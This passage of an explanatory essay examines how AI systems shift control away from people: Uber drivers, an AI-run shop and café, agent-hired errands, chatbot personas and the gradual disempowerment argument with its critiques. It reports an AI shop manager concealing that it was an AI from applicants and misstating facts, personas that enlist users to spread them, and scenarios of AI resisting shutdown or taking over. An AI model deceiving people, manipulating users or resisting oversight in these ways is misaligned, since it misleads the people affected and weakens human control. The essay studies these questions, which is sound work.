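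Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) examined what happened next in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*. They worked with a non-profit that helps drivers obtain their records under data protection law, and 258 drivers shared data on more than 1.5 million trips. Adjusted for inflation, average pay for each hour that drivers were logged in and available fell 14%, from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. Uber counts only the time drivers spend going to passengers or carrying them, and by that measure hourly pay fell 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91.

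Most of the loss therefore came from waiting. Judging by the two sets of figures, drivers were earning during about 60% of their available time before the change and 53% after it. Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25%, but its median share rose to 29%, and on some trips it took more than half. It tended to take a larger share of expensive trips. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

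Dynamic pricing may not have caused all of this. Some drivers blamed Uber's recruitment of new drivers, which would lengthen everyone's waits under any pricing system. The drivers in the study had signed up with an organisation that campaigns for gig workers, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than most. Binns and colleagues say their design cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay or waiting, though the varying split of fares follows directly from the new system.

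Drivers still choose when to log in, and they can refuse trips. But one told the researchers that when a driver refuses two trips and then gets no offers, they wonder whether the system is ignoring them and accept the next trip "whether it suits me or not". Drivers who believe that refusals count against them may stop refusing, even if the software has no such rule.

The change also made drivers' experience less useful for a while. Binns and colleagues trained statistical models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 facts about it. A model trained on trips from 2021 explained 84% of the variation in pay in 2022, but one trained on trips from 2022 predicted pay in 2023 less accurately than guessing the average. A model trained on trips from 2023 explained 89% of the variation in 2024. The new system therefore had patterns that people could perhaps learn, although no driver has as much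 data as the models did.

Drivers largely control when they work, and Uber controls what the work pays, if control is judged by whose aims determine the outcome. Uber changed its formula in February 2023, and the division of fares changed with it, though drivers' aims presumably stayed the same.

Drivers can contest some of this because a company is responsible for the app. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a ruling that they are workers and that waiting for a request counts as working time. Uber still pays only for the time from accepting a trip to finishing it. Drivers cannot see what an individual passenger paid, and Uber forbids them to ask, though its app now shows them the company's average share for the week.

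Other companies have made different choices. Binns and colleagues cite a study in which workers for Wolt, a food delivery service, found the company's algorithmic management less harsh than Uber's. They also cite research on Shipt, another delivery service, where a new pay algorithm raised some workers' pay and lowered others'.

The law also gives some protection to job applicants whom software rejects. *From Hire to Fire* describes a lawsuit against Workday, whose software screens job applications. The plaintiff had applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through Workday's systems, and alleged discrimination based on race, age and disability. A court let the case proceed as a nationwide collective action, which is not a finding of discrimination.

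A company's managers may have little control over its software. The Conversation describes how a man named Diallo lost his job because a former manager had not renewed his contract on a new computer system. Other automated systems then processed his dismissal, and his current managers could neither explain nor overrule it. Apparently neither he nor the company wanted him to leave. The software was simple and poorly designed, and the article argues that real AI might have saved his job.

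In many workplaces, people supervise the software instead. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* reports on an April 2026 MIT study of more than 20 companies. In the uses of AI the study examined, workers spent more of their time overseeing automated systems and less operating processes by hand.

### A shop with an AI manager

People decided how Uber's software should treat drivers, but at Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, an AI agent wrote the staff rules itself. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, gave the agent $100,000, a company card and a three-year lease, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. The agent, called Luna, runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. It chose the goods, prices and opening hours and hired the staff, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026).

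The shop became widely known in August 2026 after it dismissed an employee. Perrigo (2026), in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, presented the dismissal as an early glimpse of life under an AI boss. The employee, however, had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and for months gave only warnings and extra training. Andon Labs then told Luna to look up its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that Luna first recommended a formal warning and later a dismissal. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

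| Decision | Who raised it | Who chose | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a shop for profit | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Andon Labs |
| What to sell and at what price | Luna | Luna | Andon Labs |
| Whom to hire | Luna | Luna, after phone interviews | Andon Labs, which is the legal employer |
| Whether to dismiss the employee | Andon Labs | Luna, after a reminder | Andon Labs, which reviewed the choice |

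Without the reminder, the employee would probably have stayed. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought a human boss would have fired them much sooner. But Luna's judgement may have mattered once the question came up. Petersson said the lab would have stepped in if the decision had been illegal or unethical, a standard that allows choices the lab would not have made itself. If Luna had kept to its first recommendation, the employee might still work there.

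The hiring is better evidence that an agent can make important decisions about people's lives. Luna offered some applicants a job after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It rejected computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. A different agent might have hired them. Luna also did not always tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked, because it expected that telling them would put off good candidates.

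Luna seems to have had little day-to-day authority over the staff. One employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had and called his boss "a damn near non-entity". But Moneywise reports that Luna watched the staff through security cameras and changed the employee handbook after seeing someone use a phone during a quiet period.

The shop has made sales but no profit. Its balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200, and Ynet reports that Petersson blamed Luna's lenient management. Some of that money must have gone on stock and setup, so the fall is a poor measure of how well Luna manages people. Luna's mistakes are easier to judge. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. When two doctors tried to buy mugs in June, Luna was offline, and the employee in the shop had no authority to take their money. The purchase took about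 two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken.

Andon Labs benefits from the attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the company. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop", and Fortune (2026) reports that Petersson describes Andon Labs' businesses as having no human decision-makers. That is an exaggeration, since people at the company set the goal, guarantee the wages and prompted the dismissal. To its credit, the company disclosed that it had prompted the dismissal. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes its statement that this was "a single event" and that "we had to remind her to act".

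*On Running a Real Business*, written in Luna's voice on Andon Market's own website, gives another account of who decides. It says that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and refers problems to "the Board". This may be true of routine orders and schedules, but Luna's statements are not very reliable. Luna once told an interviewer why it had chosen a particular brand of tea, then admitted by email that the shop did not sell tea.

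Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona hired the baristas. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they told it the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The staff displayed its stranger purchases to customers on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame".

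Mona's baristas knew more about running a café than Mona did, but it still gave the orders because Andon Labs had put it in charge. An AI system can therefore become someone's boss without being smarter than them, just as a human manager can.

People can also take control of an agent by persuading it. In Project Vend, an earlier experiment by Andon Labs and Anthropic, an agent called Claudius ran a small shop for Anthropic's staff. Claudius had formal control of the prices, but The Next Web reports that staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. A later version with a better model and better tools mostly stopped losing money, but Anthropic still found it naive about contracts and impostors.

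### Agents that hire people for errands

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents search for people, book them and pay them from a digital wallet, as Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* explains. The jobs include collecting parcels, taking photographs and attending meetings.

The number of people who signed up for RentAHuman is a poor measure of how much work they did. The founder reported 10,000 users within 48 hours, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, which described the site as probably a joke. Reid's *RentAHuman lets 500,000 humans work for AI bots* (2026) put the figure at more than 500,000 by the end of the month. But when the site claimed over 70,000 people, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles, according to Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human*. A $40 job to collect a parcel attracted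 30 applicants, but nobody completed it. The reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing.

People who did find work could have trouble getting paid. Dohler notes in *When AI Agents Hired Me* that early on only cryptocurrency payments worked reliably, and that it was unclear who would be liable if something went wrong. The company now says on its Y Combinator page that it collects data for AI and robotics companies and is trying out a laundromat with an AI manager. These may be real jobs, but the description doesn't show how many people have done them or how much they earned.

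Whoever runs the agent probably sets the aim of most such errands. If that person wanted a different parcel, the agent would send the worker to a different address, much as a secretary booking a courier might. The agent has more influence when it chooses among 30 applicants or decides what to pay. The owner can switch the agent off and the worker can refuse the job, but with 30 people competing for one errand, a worker who refuses may lose the job without changing its terms. The worker also might not know whose agent it is, whereas Uber's drivers know which company to sue.

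### Leaders who cannot assess the advice

A government official who consults a chatbot is its user and has formal authority over the decision. In July 2025 an audience member asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, what worried him most about AI. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), Altman feared that an enemy might misuse superintelligence, or that a system might resist people's attempts to switch it off. He also feared that models could "kind of accidentally take over the world" because people depend on systems they cannot understand.

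Altman asked what would happen if a future ChatGPT became so capable that the US president could not do better than follow its recommendations, but could not really understand them. He imagined handing over the running of OpenAI in the same way. He said each decision to follow the system might be right, but society would have transferred much of its decision-making to it.

Altman was describing a possible future and did not say that any leader had done this. He also said OpenAI was providing its services to many government employees, but their access to a chatbot does not show that it influences policy. He has a commercial interest in people believing that his product will one day outthink a president, although warning them about relying on it too much would be an unusual way to promote it.

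Presidents already follow advice they cannot assess, for example on epidemics or nuclear weapons. They can ask other experts to examine it, and opponents and journalists may examine it on their own initiative. These checks would be much weaker if everyone consulted the same model.

If a president asked an AI system for a plan to shorten hospital waiting lists and told it to give rural patients priority, the system would probably adjust the plan accordingly. But its own leanings might still determine whether it recommended private clinics or more nurses, and the president could not easily tell that they had.

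Altman said he would not want to trust his medical care to ChatGPT without a human doctor, even though he thinks it diagnoses better than most doctors. Leaders may also want to keep human advisers. But if those advisers cannot understand the system's reasoning either, they will add little to the leaders' control.

### Personas that enlist their users

Some chatbot users seem to have taken up causes that came from the chatbot. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) searched hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, for people posting on behalf of chatbot characters. These characters, which Lopez called Spiral Personas, claimed to be sentient and wrote in a quasi-religious style about "the Spiral" and recursion (described in CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a shorter version of the account). Some posts were "seeds" or "spores", texts that could bring out a similar persona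 in someone else's chatbot.

Lopez set out to study psychosis linked to chatbots but decided this was the wrong category, because most of these users had not lost touch with reality. She thought many cases were fairly harmless, but she compared most to parasitism because the persona spread through the user's efforts and seemed to serve its own interests.

A persona could spread in this way without wanting anything. A chain letter spreads because its wording persuades people to copy it, and text that persuades chatbot users to repost it could spread for the same reason.

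Different people's personas had very similar obsessions, which is the best sign that the models' leanings influenced these users. The obsessions would probably have varied more if they had come only from the users. But users could also read and imitate one another's posts. Lopez looked specifically for such accounts, so her search cannot show how common they are, and a public post does not show whether the user or the chatbot first raised the subject.

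Critics have questioned the comparison with parasites more than the observations. In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas says that the language of parasitism has so far been mostly descriptive and asks what predictions follow from it. One possible prediction is that a persona can harm its users and still survive if it spreads quickly to new ones, but not if it stays with one user. In *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"*, Nyx (2026) praises Lopez's fieldwork but disputes two of Lopez's main claims. *Dialectic or Spiral?* (2025) defends long partnerships with AI personas if people enter them deliberately, and says they can help with creative work and reflection. It also warns that these partnerships can make people dependent, narrow their thinking and distort their sense of self.

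Users who believe a persona is sentient may also think they are helping someone in danger. Their wish to protect others could be entirely their own, even if the chatbot had given them a false belief about who needed protection. That false belief alone would count as disempowerment under Sharma and colleagues' definition.

Other users joined a campaign called Keep4o to stop OpenAI from retiring its GPT-4o model. This is weaker evidence that a system was directing people, because customers often campaign to save products they like, even ones that cannot talk to them, such as television series. To find out whether GPT-4o recruited its supporters, researchers would need to check whether it encouraged them to campaign, and whether similar users of a model that didn't encourage them campaigned just as much.

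## From single users to whole societies: the gradual disempowerment argument

A president who relies on an AI system can still stop using it, at least in principle. That becomes harder when ministries, companies and rival governments all rely on such systems, because whoever gives them up alone will probably fall behind. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could lose control of its future in this way even if no AI system ever tries to take control.

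The gradual disempowerment argument requires only that AI become cheaper or better than people at most of the jobs that keep a society running, whereas the argument from superior intelligence requires a machine that outwits everyone. At first, mainly AI researchers discussed the argument, but CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* brought it to a general audience in October 2026, with a headline suggesting that this scenario may be the hardest to stop.

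### Six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems serve people fairly well at present, though nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems serving them partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
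3. If AI takes over much of that work and thought, both kinds of influence will weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can make the others worse.
6. If enough of them drift together, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even unable to keep themselves alive.

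The second claim is the central one. A company in a remote mining town might pay for a school and a clinic because it needs healthy workers who will stay. If machines replaced the miners, the company would have much less reason to pay for the school and clinic, even if its directors were no crueller than before. The residents might still elect the town council, but a strike would no longer cost the company anything. They would have lost an unwritten protection that they may not have known they depended on.

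### What an economy, a state and a culture need people for

Most people work for wages, which gives them influence in two ways. Employers have to offer conditions that workers will accept, and companies have to make things that workers want to buy. If AI does most of the work, a growing share of spending may come from companies buying chips, electricity and services from one another. Producers would then have more reason to serve those companies and less to serve households.

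People could lose influence over the economy while becoming richer. Kulveit and colleagues therefore distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they also become less able to meet their own needs. The figures below are invented and assume that the economy grows tenfold and people's spending doubles. In the last column, AI companies also bid up the price of land and energy until the things people buy cost three times as much.

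| | Today | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All spending | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Spending by people | 70 | 140 | 140 |
| People's share of spending | 70% | 14% | 14% |
| What people can buy, at today's prices | 70 | 140 | 47 |

In the second column, people live twice as well as they do today, and many would not feel that they had lost anything. But they would be less able to prevent the change to the third column.

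Governments also need people, above all as taxpayers. A government that taxes wages has a reason to keep its citizens educated and employed, and citizens who pay can demand a say in return. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits to have little incentive to ensure its citizens are represented. They compare it to states that live on oil revenue, many of which give their citizens little say. Norway is an exception, since it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. A state's source of income therefore doesn't determine how it treats its people, though it presumably helps to have strong institutions before the money arrives.

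Rulers need soldiers, police and officials too. An order to fire on a crowd can fail because the soldiers refuse, and an official who thinks a policy is illegal can delay it or tell a journalist. Automated security forces and government offices would remove this check unless somebody built a replacement. This may be the most dangerous change in the argument, because it would make the others harder to reverse.

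The argument about culture is more speculative. Until recently, ideas spread only if people remembered and repeated them. This put some limit on how harmful an idea could be, since one that ruined everybody who held it would have nobody left to spread it. AI systems can now write, recommend and summarise material for other AI systems, so an idea could in principle spread widely without appealing to many people. The chatbot personas that produced "seeds" for other people's chatbots still needed users to post them, but an AI agent with its own account could post them itself.

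It is less clear that such a culture would turn against people. Human readers and viewers would still choose much of what they consume, and AI could produce arguments for human control as easily as against it. A more plausible worry is that people who become attached to an AI system as a friend or partner may support giving such systems money, legal rights or a vote. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites an experiment in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak.

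### Why careful users may fall behind

A company that wants to keep people in charge has to compete with companies that don't. Suppose $5,000 a month pays for either one person or five AI workers that each do as much as the person. With $10,000 a month, a company that employs one person and spends the rest on AI gets the work of six people, while a company that uses only AI gets the work of ten. Unless customers will pay extra for human involvement, the second company can charge less.

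The same pressure applies to decisions. If AI systems can decide in seconds what a committee would discuss for a week, a company that relies on the committee will be slower to change its prices or respond to a shortage. Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers who resist this pressure to lose their place to those who do not.

The coin-flip trial suggests how this could begin with single users. Analysts with an agent worked faster and made fewer serious mistakes, so an employer would have good reason to prefer them. The employer would then get more reports that depend on an agent's leanings, without having wanted that. Among analysts who use agents, those who accept suggestions without a long discussion will often be the fastest. People working with AI systems may therefore keep outperforming people who work alone, while their own judgement contributes less and less to the work.

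The essay *I started with a workplace question* similarly suggests that individual habits of relying on AI could be one small-scale cause of gradual disempowerment, because people may become less able over time to challenge its output.

Competition can change a whole industry even if no company changes its policy. Suppose that companies which delegate nearly everything produce a tenth of an industry's output and grow by 30% a year, while the rest keep people in charge and grow by 10%. After 20 years, the first group will produce about 76% of the output. If delegating added only one percentage point to growth, so that the first group grew by 11%, its share would be only about 12%. The argument depends a good deal on how large the advantage is, and on how long it lasts once the other companies start to copy the practices that work.

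Butler's *Erewhon* had already described a takeover in small, welcome steps, but the closest forerunner of the gradual disempowerment argument is Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Christiano argued that it is easier to train machines to pursue what people can measure than what people care about. Police forces, for instance, might reduce reported crimes without making anyone safer. As more of society ran on such measures, people would find it harder to understand or change what was happening, an outcome he called "going out with a whimper".

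In Christiano's account, AI systems pursue the wrong things because their training rewards a poor substitute for what people want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if every AI system did what its user or owner asked. Each company's AI would serve that company and each ministry's AI would serve that ministry, but the pressures on companies and ministries could still take control away from people.

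### How losses could spread and become permanent

People whose wages were falling could vote for a government that promised to protect them, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the companies gaining from automation would use their new wealth to influence both policy and public opinion. If they succeeded, they would grow further and have more money to spend on influence. AI could also give governments more influence over what citizens think, making it harder for citizens to organise. Protecting people's wages thus depends on politics and public opinion, which are under pressure at the same time.

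*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how governments might lose the ability to respond. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can.) Systems that compete for attention would keep visible emergencies at the top of the agenda. Ministries would move their best analysts from slow problems to urgent ones, and economists who could have forecast a crisis would eventually leave. With fewer capable people, ministries would delegate more to AI. The values their AI systems had learned would grow out of date, and nobody would be left who could revise them.

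In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity to govern falls below the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. The usual remedies, such as procedures for contesting an AI system's decisions, only delay this to between 25 and 35 years. A simulation can show that the assumed processes would lead to a permanent loss of that capacity if nothing counteracted them, but the dates deserve little weight because they depend on how fast the modeller assumes each process runs.

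Permanence is the hardest part of the argument to establish. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define permanent disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to restore it, even if people survive and prosper. They stress that delegation alone does not bring this about, because people may still have the right to decide, other systems or workers to turn to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how all of these would fail.

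RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, gives some reasons why people might be unable to take back control from AI systems. The systems would have to agree to give it back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from thousands of connected decisions would be costly and complicated. Losing skills would be a problem for a single hospital and a harder one for a whole health service, which could not borrow doctors from a neighbour that had lost the same skills.

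### If everyone had a loyal representative

The most serious objection to the argument is that AI will do most of the work, but people would not lose control as a result. It assumes that developers achieve intent alignment, meaning that AI systems try to do what their users want, and that everyone has a capable AI representative loyal to them. Maria is an imaginary shareholder in a company whose managers propose to let an AI system run it permanently, with no further votes. She hasn't read the proposal and wouldn't understand it. Her representative has read it, tells her that she would lose control of her money, and offers to vote against it.

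For this to work, Maria only has to want to keep what she has. She doesn't need to care about humanity or coordinate with anyone. Directors, ministers and voters would have similar motives and similar advice. So humanity as a whole would lose control only if a great many people who now hold power gave it away against their own interests, after a trustworthy adviser had warned them. Critics find this hard to believe. Companies exist to make their shareholders richer, and shareholders would not get richer by losing all say over the profits.

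The critics also doubt that competition would punish Maria for keeping control. Her representative could invest her money as ruthlessly as a system that answered to nobody, as long as she had the final say over how to use the proceeds. A related idea, which Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, is that people with equally capable and loyal AI could do whatever an AI system with its own aims could do to gain influence. People might still lose some influence, though nowhere near all of it, by being less single-minded. If such a system started with 1% of the world's resources and invested everything, while people had 99% and invested a tenth of it, the system would make about 9% of all investments.

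Much of the disagreement is about whether keeping humans in charge is a one-time expense or a recurring one. Take two companies of equal size that could both grow by 30% a year. If one spends a tenth of its resources at the start to make sure that its AI is loyal, it will always be 90% as large as the other. If human control instead lowers its growth to 20% a year, it will be about a fifth as large as the other after 20 years. Having people review an AI system's decisions is a recurring expense. Making the system loyal could be mostly a one-time expense, though companies would have to check each new model.

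Supporting people who can no longer earn a living need not be ruinous either. If the economy grew a hundredfold, giving everybody today's average standard of living would take about 1% of output, as long as the things people need did not become much more expensive. The critics conclude that a lasting loss of human control would first require either disloyal AI systems or a small group of people using loyal ones to take power from everybody else. They consider both serious dangers, but different from the one Kulveit and colleagues describe.

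### What a representative could not do

Defenders of the argument reply that some problems are nobody's fault and that no single adviser can solve them. Two countries in an arms race might each have a loyal and brilliant AI diplomat. Each diplomat could truthfully report that the race is dangerous for both countries, but that stopping alone would be worse than continuing. Better diplomats might find an agreement that people had missed, but they might also invent new threats and commitments that make an agreement harder. Defenders admit that it is an open question whether coordination becomes easier or harder when everyone gets smarter at once.

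Representatives would also protect people unequally, because a representative can only work with what its user has. Maria's representative can defend her shares, but her neighbour Tom has no savings and lives on his wages. When AI makes his work worthless, his equally loyal representative has very little to bargain with. Defenders compare people in his position to monkeys in a valuable forest beside a growing city. Some monkeys have human lawyers who sincerely want to help them, but the city's economy runs on dealings between humans. Rents and taxes eventually force even the monkeys with investments to sell.

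People also ignore good advice. Governments have had detailed warnings about climate change for decades but have done less than the warnings call for. The leaders of some AI companies say that their own technology could be catastrophic, but they keep building it because otherwise a competitor would. An AI representative might even be unable to give the most useful advice. If the only effective remedy were a radical reform of the government, a representative regulated by that government might decline to help bring it about.

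The critics can accept most of this, because their objection doesn't require everyone to listen to their representatives. If a tenth of people took the advice, those people would keep their influence, and humanity as a whole would not have lost control. The other nine-tenths could still lose their influence. The objection therefore makes it less likely that power passes from all people to machines, but it does much less to show that ordinary people would keep their power.

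The remaining reply concerns what people want, and the research on advisers gives it empirical support. A loyal representative tries to satisfy its user's wishes, but those wishes often conflict. Tom wants to keep a say in how his town is run, and he also wants never to attend another meeting. If his representative reminds him how tedious the meetings are, he may hand over his vote, but if it reminds him what the council could do to his street, he may keep it. The representative can honestly claim to have followed his wishes either way.

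A developer could try to prevent this by building representatives that favor the wishes people would endorse after careful thought. But then the developer or the system has to decide which wishes those are. A representative that follows Tom's passing moods may let him give away his influence, but one that makes him wiser is directing him to some extent. So the loyalty that the objection relies on is harder to define than it first appears.

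Even Maria has less control than it seems. She keeps the final say over her money, so the outcome changes if her aims do. But if her representative makes a thousand investment decisions a day that she could not follow, its leanings will determine nearly everything her aims don't. She would have kept her power in the sense that matters to the critics, but she would direct her affairs mainly as a passenger directs a taxi, by choosing the destination.

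### Whether people would put up with it

In August 2026, Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticised gradual scenarios for leaving out the many people who would probably be angry if their society were losing control of its future. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes things worse but none that would slow the process. In his view, they treat technology as a force that develops by its own logic while the public looks on.

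Workers have resisted new technology many times. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička points out that AI now threatens many skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were. He can also imagine an opposing bloc of "AI loyalists", whose jobs and incomes depend on the technology, and serious conflict between the two groups.

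He also doubts that AI will spread in the same way everywhere. The European Union has stricter rules and stronger protection for workers, China's government tightly controls companies and public debate, and the United States has relied mostly on voluntary measures. A country that delegated less to AI could show others what they were giving up. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably answer that such a country would grow more slowly, but trade and alliances have often allowed slower-growing countries to keep their own way of life.

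Jedlička's most original suggestion is that fear of advanced AI could change society before advanced AI exists. People who believe such a system is coming may protest, regulate or panic, and their reaction may redirect or stop the technology, so predicting disempowerment could help prevent it. He calls such a change a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, the supposed point at which AI begins to improve itself beyond human understanding.

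Jedlička's criticism makes a smooth and uniform decline look unlikely, but it is weaker against the central idea. He acknowledges that the Luddites' revolt was short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and the scriptwriters could stop productions only because studios could not yet replace them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, this kind of power shrinks as AI improves, so resistance would be most likely to succeed early on, when the harm is still hard to see. Jedlička also accepts that some paths could end in disempowerment, and that a failed revolt might leave those in power stronger than before.

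### Old elites and kind successors

Some readers object to the first of the six claims, that societies now serve people fairly well. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions in the United States between 1981 and 2002. They found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. These readers argue that ordinary people began losing influence long before chatbots, and that AI is merely the newest tool of companies and officials who already had too much influence.

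Kulveit and colleagues claim only that present arrangements serve people to some degree and that AI could reduce this, not that these arrangements are just. If anything, the finding by Gilens and Page supports the claim about AI. If votes have so little effect on policy, elites' need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers may have protected people more than elections have. Disempowerment by AI would be harder to detect if the objection is right, because a fall in ordinary people's influence during the 2020s could be part of an older trend.

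If a few hundred people owned the AI systems that did all the work, nearly everyone else would have lost control to those owners rather than to machines. Past elites could seldom take that much control, because even a dictator needed thousands of people to obey. Loyal AI would remove that need. Successful intent alignment, which protects against machines with aims of their own, could therefore make this outcome easier to bring about.

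Others do not think a handover to AI would necessarily be bad. Some would settle for a future in which people live like housecats, well fed and cared for by beings whose affairs they don't understand. Others care whether decisions are wise and considerate, not whether humans make them. Giving up power can be reasonable, as it is for Bales's basketball players, who accept their coach's power and benefit from it. Pettit would answer that people with a kind owner are still not free.

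One can object to a gradual handover without settling that dispute. A society that chose its successors carefully could at least try to make sure they were kind, and could keep the right to change its mind for as long as possible. In the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, nobody chooses the successors. Companies and states keep whichever AI systems help them grow, and there is no particular reason to expect those systems to look after people who are no longer useful.

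### What can be measured now

Researchers can already check some of the argument's claims about the present. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking workers' share of national income, the share of important company decisions that AI makes, how much popular culture AI produces, and how complicated laws have become. The complexity of laws matters because people can hardly control laws they can't understand. The table lists some measures for the main premises and reasons to be careful with each.

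| Premise | Possible measure | Other things that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| The economy needs human work less | Workers' share of national income | Weaker unions, trade, rising rents |
| States depend less on their citizens | Share of tax revenue that comes from wages | Tax reforms, an ageing population |
| Culture passes through fewer human minds | Share of widely read or watched material that AI made | People may still choose and edit this material |
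| Competition punishes human control | Growth of similar companies that delegate different amounts | Well-run companies may adopt AI sooner |
| People could not take control back | How well organisations work during a planned week without AI | Stored-up work, extra effort during the test |

A change in one of these figures would not mean much by itself. It would be more worrying if several changed together, and changed most in the places that had delegated the most to AI. Even then, we could not tell from the figures whether the loss was permanent. The rise in risky Claude.ai conversations during 2025 is little help with this question because it concerns individual users, not institutions.

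The closest thing to an index comes from RAND, a US research organisation. Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon modelled the loss of human control using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. They examined how many people and how many AI systems belong to decisive coalitions, groups that can settle a matter if their members agree.

For example, in a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members who agree can settle a question, and there are ten possible groups of three. If AI systems take over seats one at a time, the number of groups in which three people can decide without an AI vote falls from ten to four, then one, then zero.

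| People on the committee | AI systems | Groups of three made up only of people | Groups of three made up only of AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Replacing the first of the five members with an AI system removes six of the ten three-person groups that could win a vote, although people still hold four seats. After a second replacement, the three remaining people can outvote the AI systems only if they all agree. A third replacement looks no bigger than the first two, but it lets the AI systems decide everything among themselves.

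RAND describes three ways in which people could lose control of such a group. AI can replace them in the decision, join them as a voting member, or determine which options they see. Boudreaux calls the last one agenda control and considers it the most subtle. Even a committee of five people could be choosing from a list an AI system drew up, as Ruth did with her three careers.

Boudreaux suggests detecting such changes by tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision a system handles. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" that governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making. Developers already test new models for other dangers, such as helping with a cyberattack. The audits were still in development in June 2026, so no published index could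 show whether people were losing control or how fast.

The rate at which people override AI would be easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose a system gets 10% of its answers wrong and its users catch 80% of the mistakes, and so override 8% of its answers. If the system improves until only 1% of its answers are wrong, and users still catch 80% of the mistakes, the override rate will fall to 0.8%. It will also fall to 0.8% if the system doesn't improve but its users become careless and catch only 8% of its mistakes. An auditor could tell these cases apart by independently checking a sample of the answers, but only where somebody can still recognise a mistake.

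The override rate would not capture agenda control, because people cannot override the omission of an option they have never heard of. Auditors could measure it by asking some decision-makers to list their options before seeing the system's list, then comparing the two. Boudreaux similarly writes down his ideas in his own work before he asks an AI model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

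## Ways to keep the user in charge, and how well they work

Writing down one's own ideas before consulting an AI model, as Boudreaux does, is among the easiest ways to stay in charge. It mainly helps users keep control over which options they consider. Other methods help people check the result, keep the skills to work without the system, or change what the system aims at, and some of them take a lot of time.

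### Open choices

In the coin-flip trial, taking a position first may have protected analysts a little. The agent's lean had somewhat less effect on those who had already taken a side (53 percentage points, against 72 overall). This protection is uncertain because analysts weren't randomly assigned to speak first, and those who did may simply have had firmer opinions.

Having users go first may matter more when they are looking for ideas. Heydari cites research in which designers who saw AI-generated examples tended to fixate on them. People may keep thinking along the lines of a suggestion even after deleting it.

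Asking for the user's view first would also make the adviser's influence easier to measure. In the experiments in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people read about a task, such as deciding how much money to send to someone else, and said which way they were leaning before they chose. These leanings predicted the control group's choices in 29 of 30 tasks. An assistant could record the user's leaning and show it again at the end. This would help experts recognise when they have deferred, a need that Herdağdelen and colleagues raise. But a sycophantic assistant that saw the leaning would know what to agree with, so the software should probably hide it from the model until the model has given its advice.

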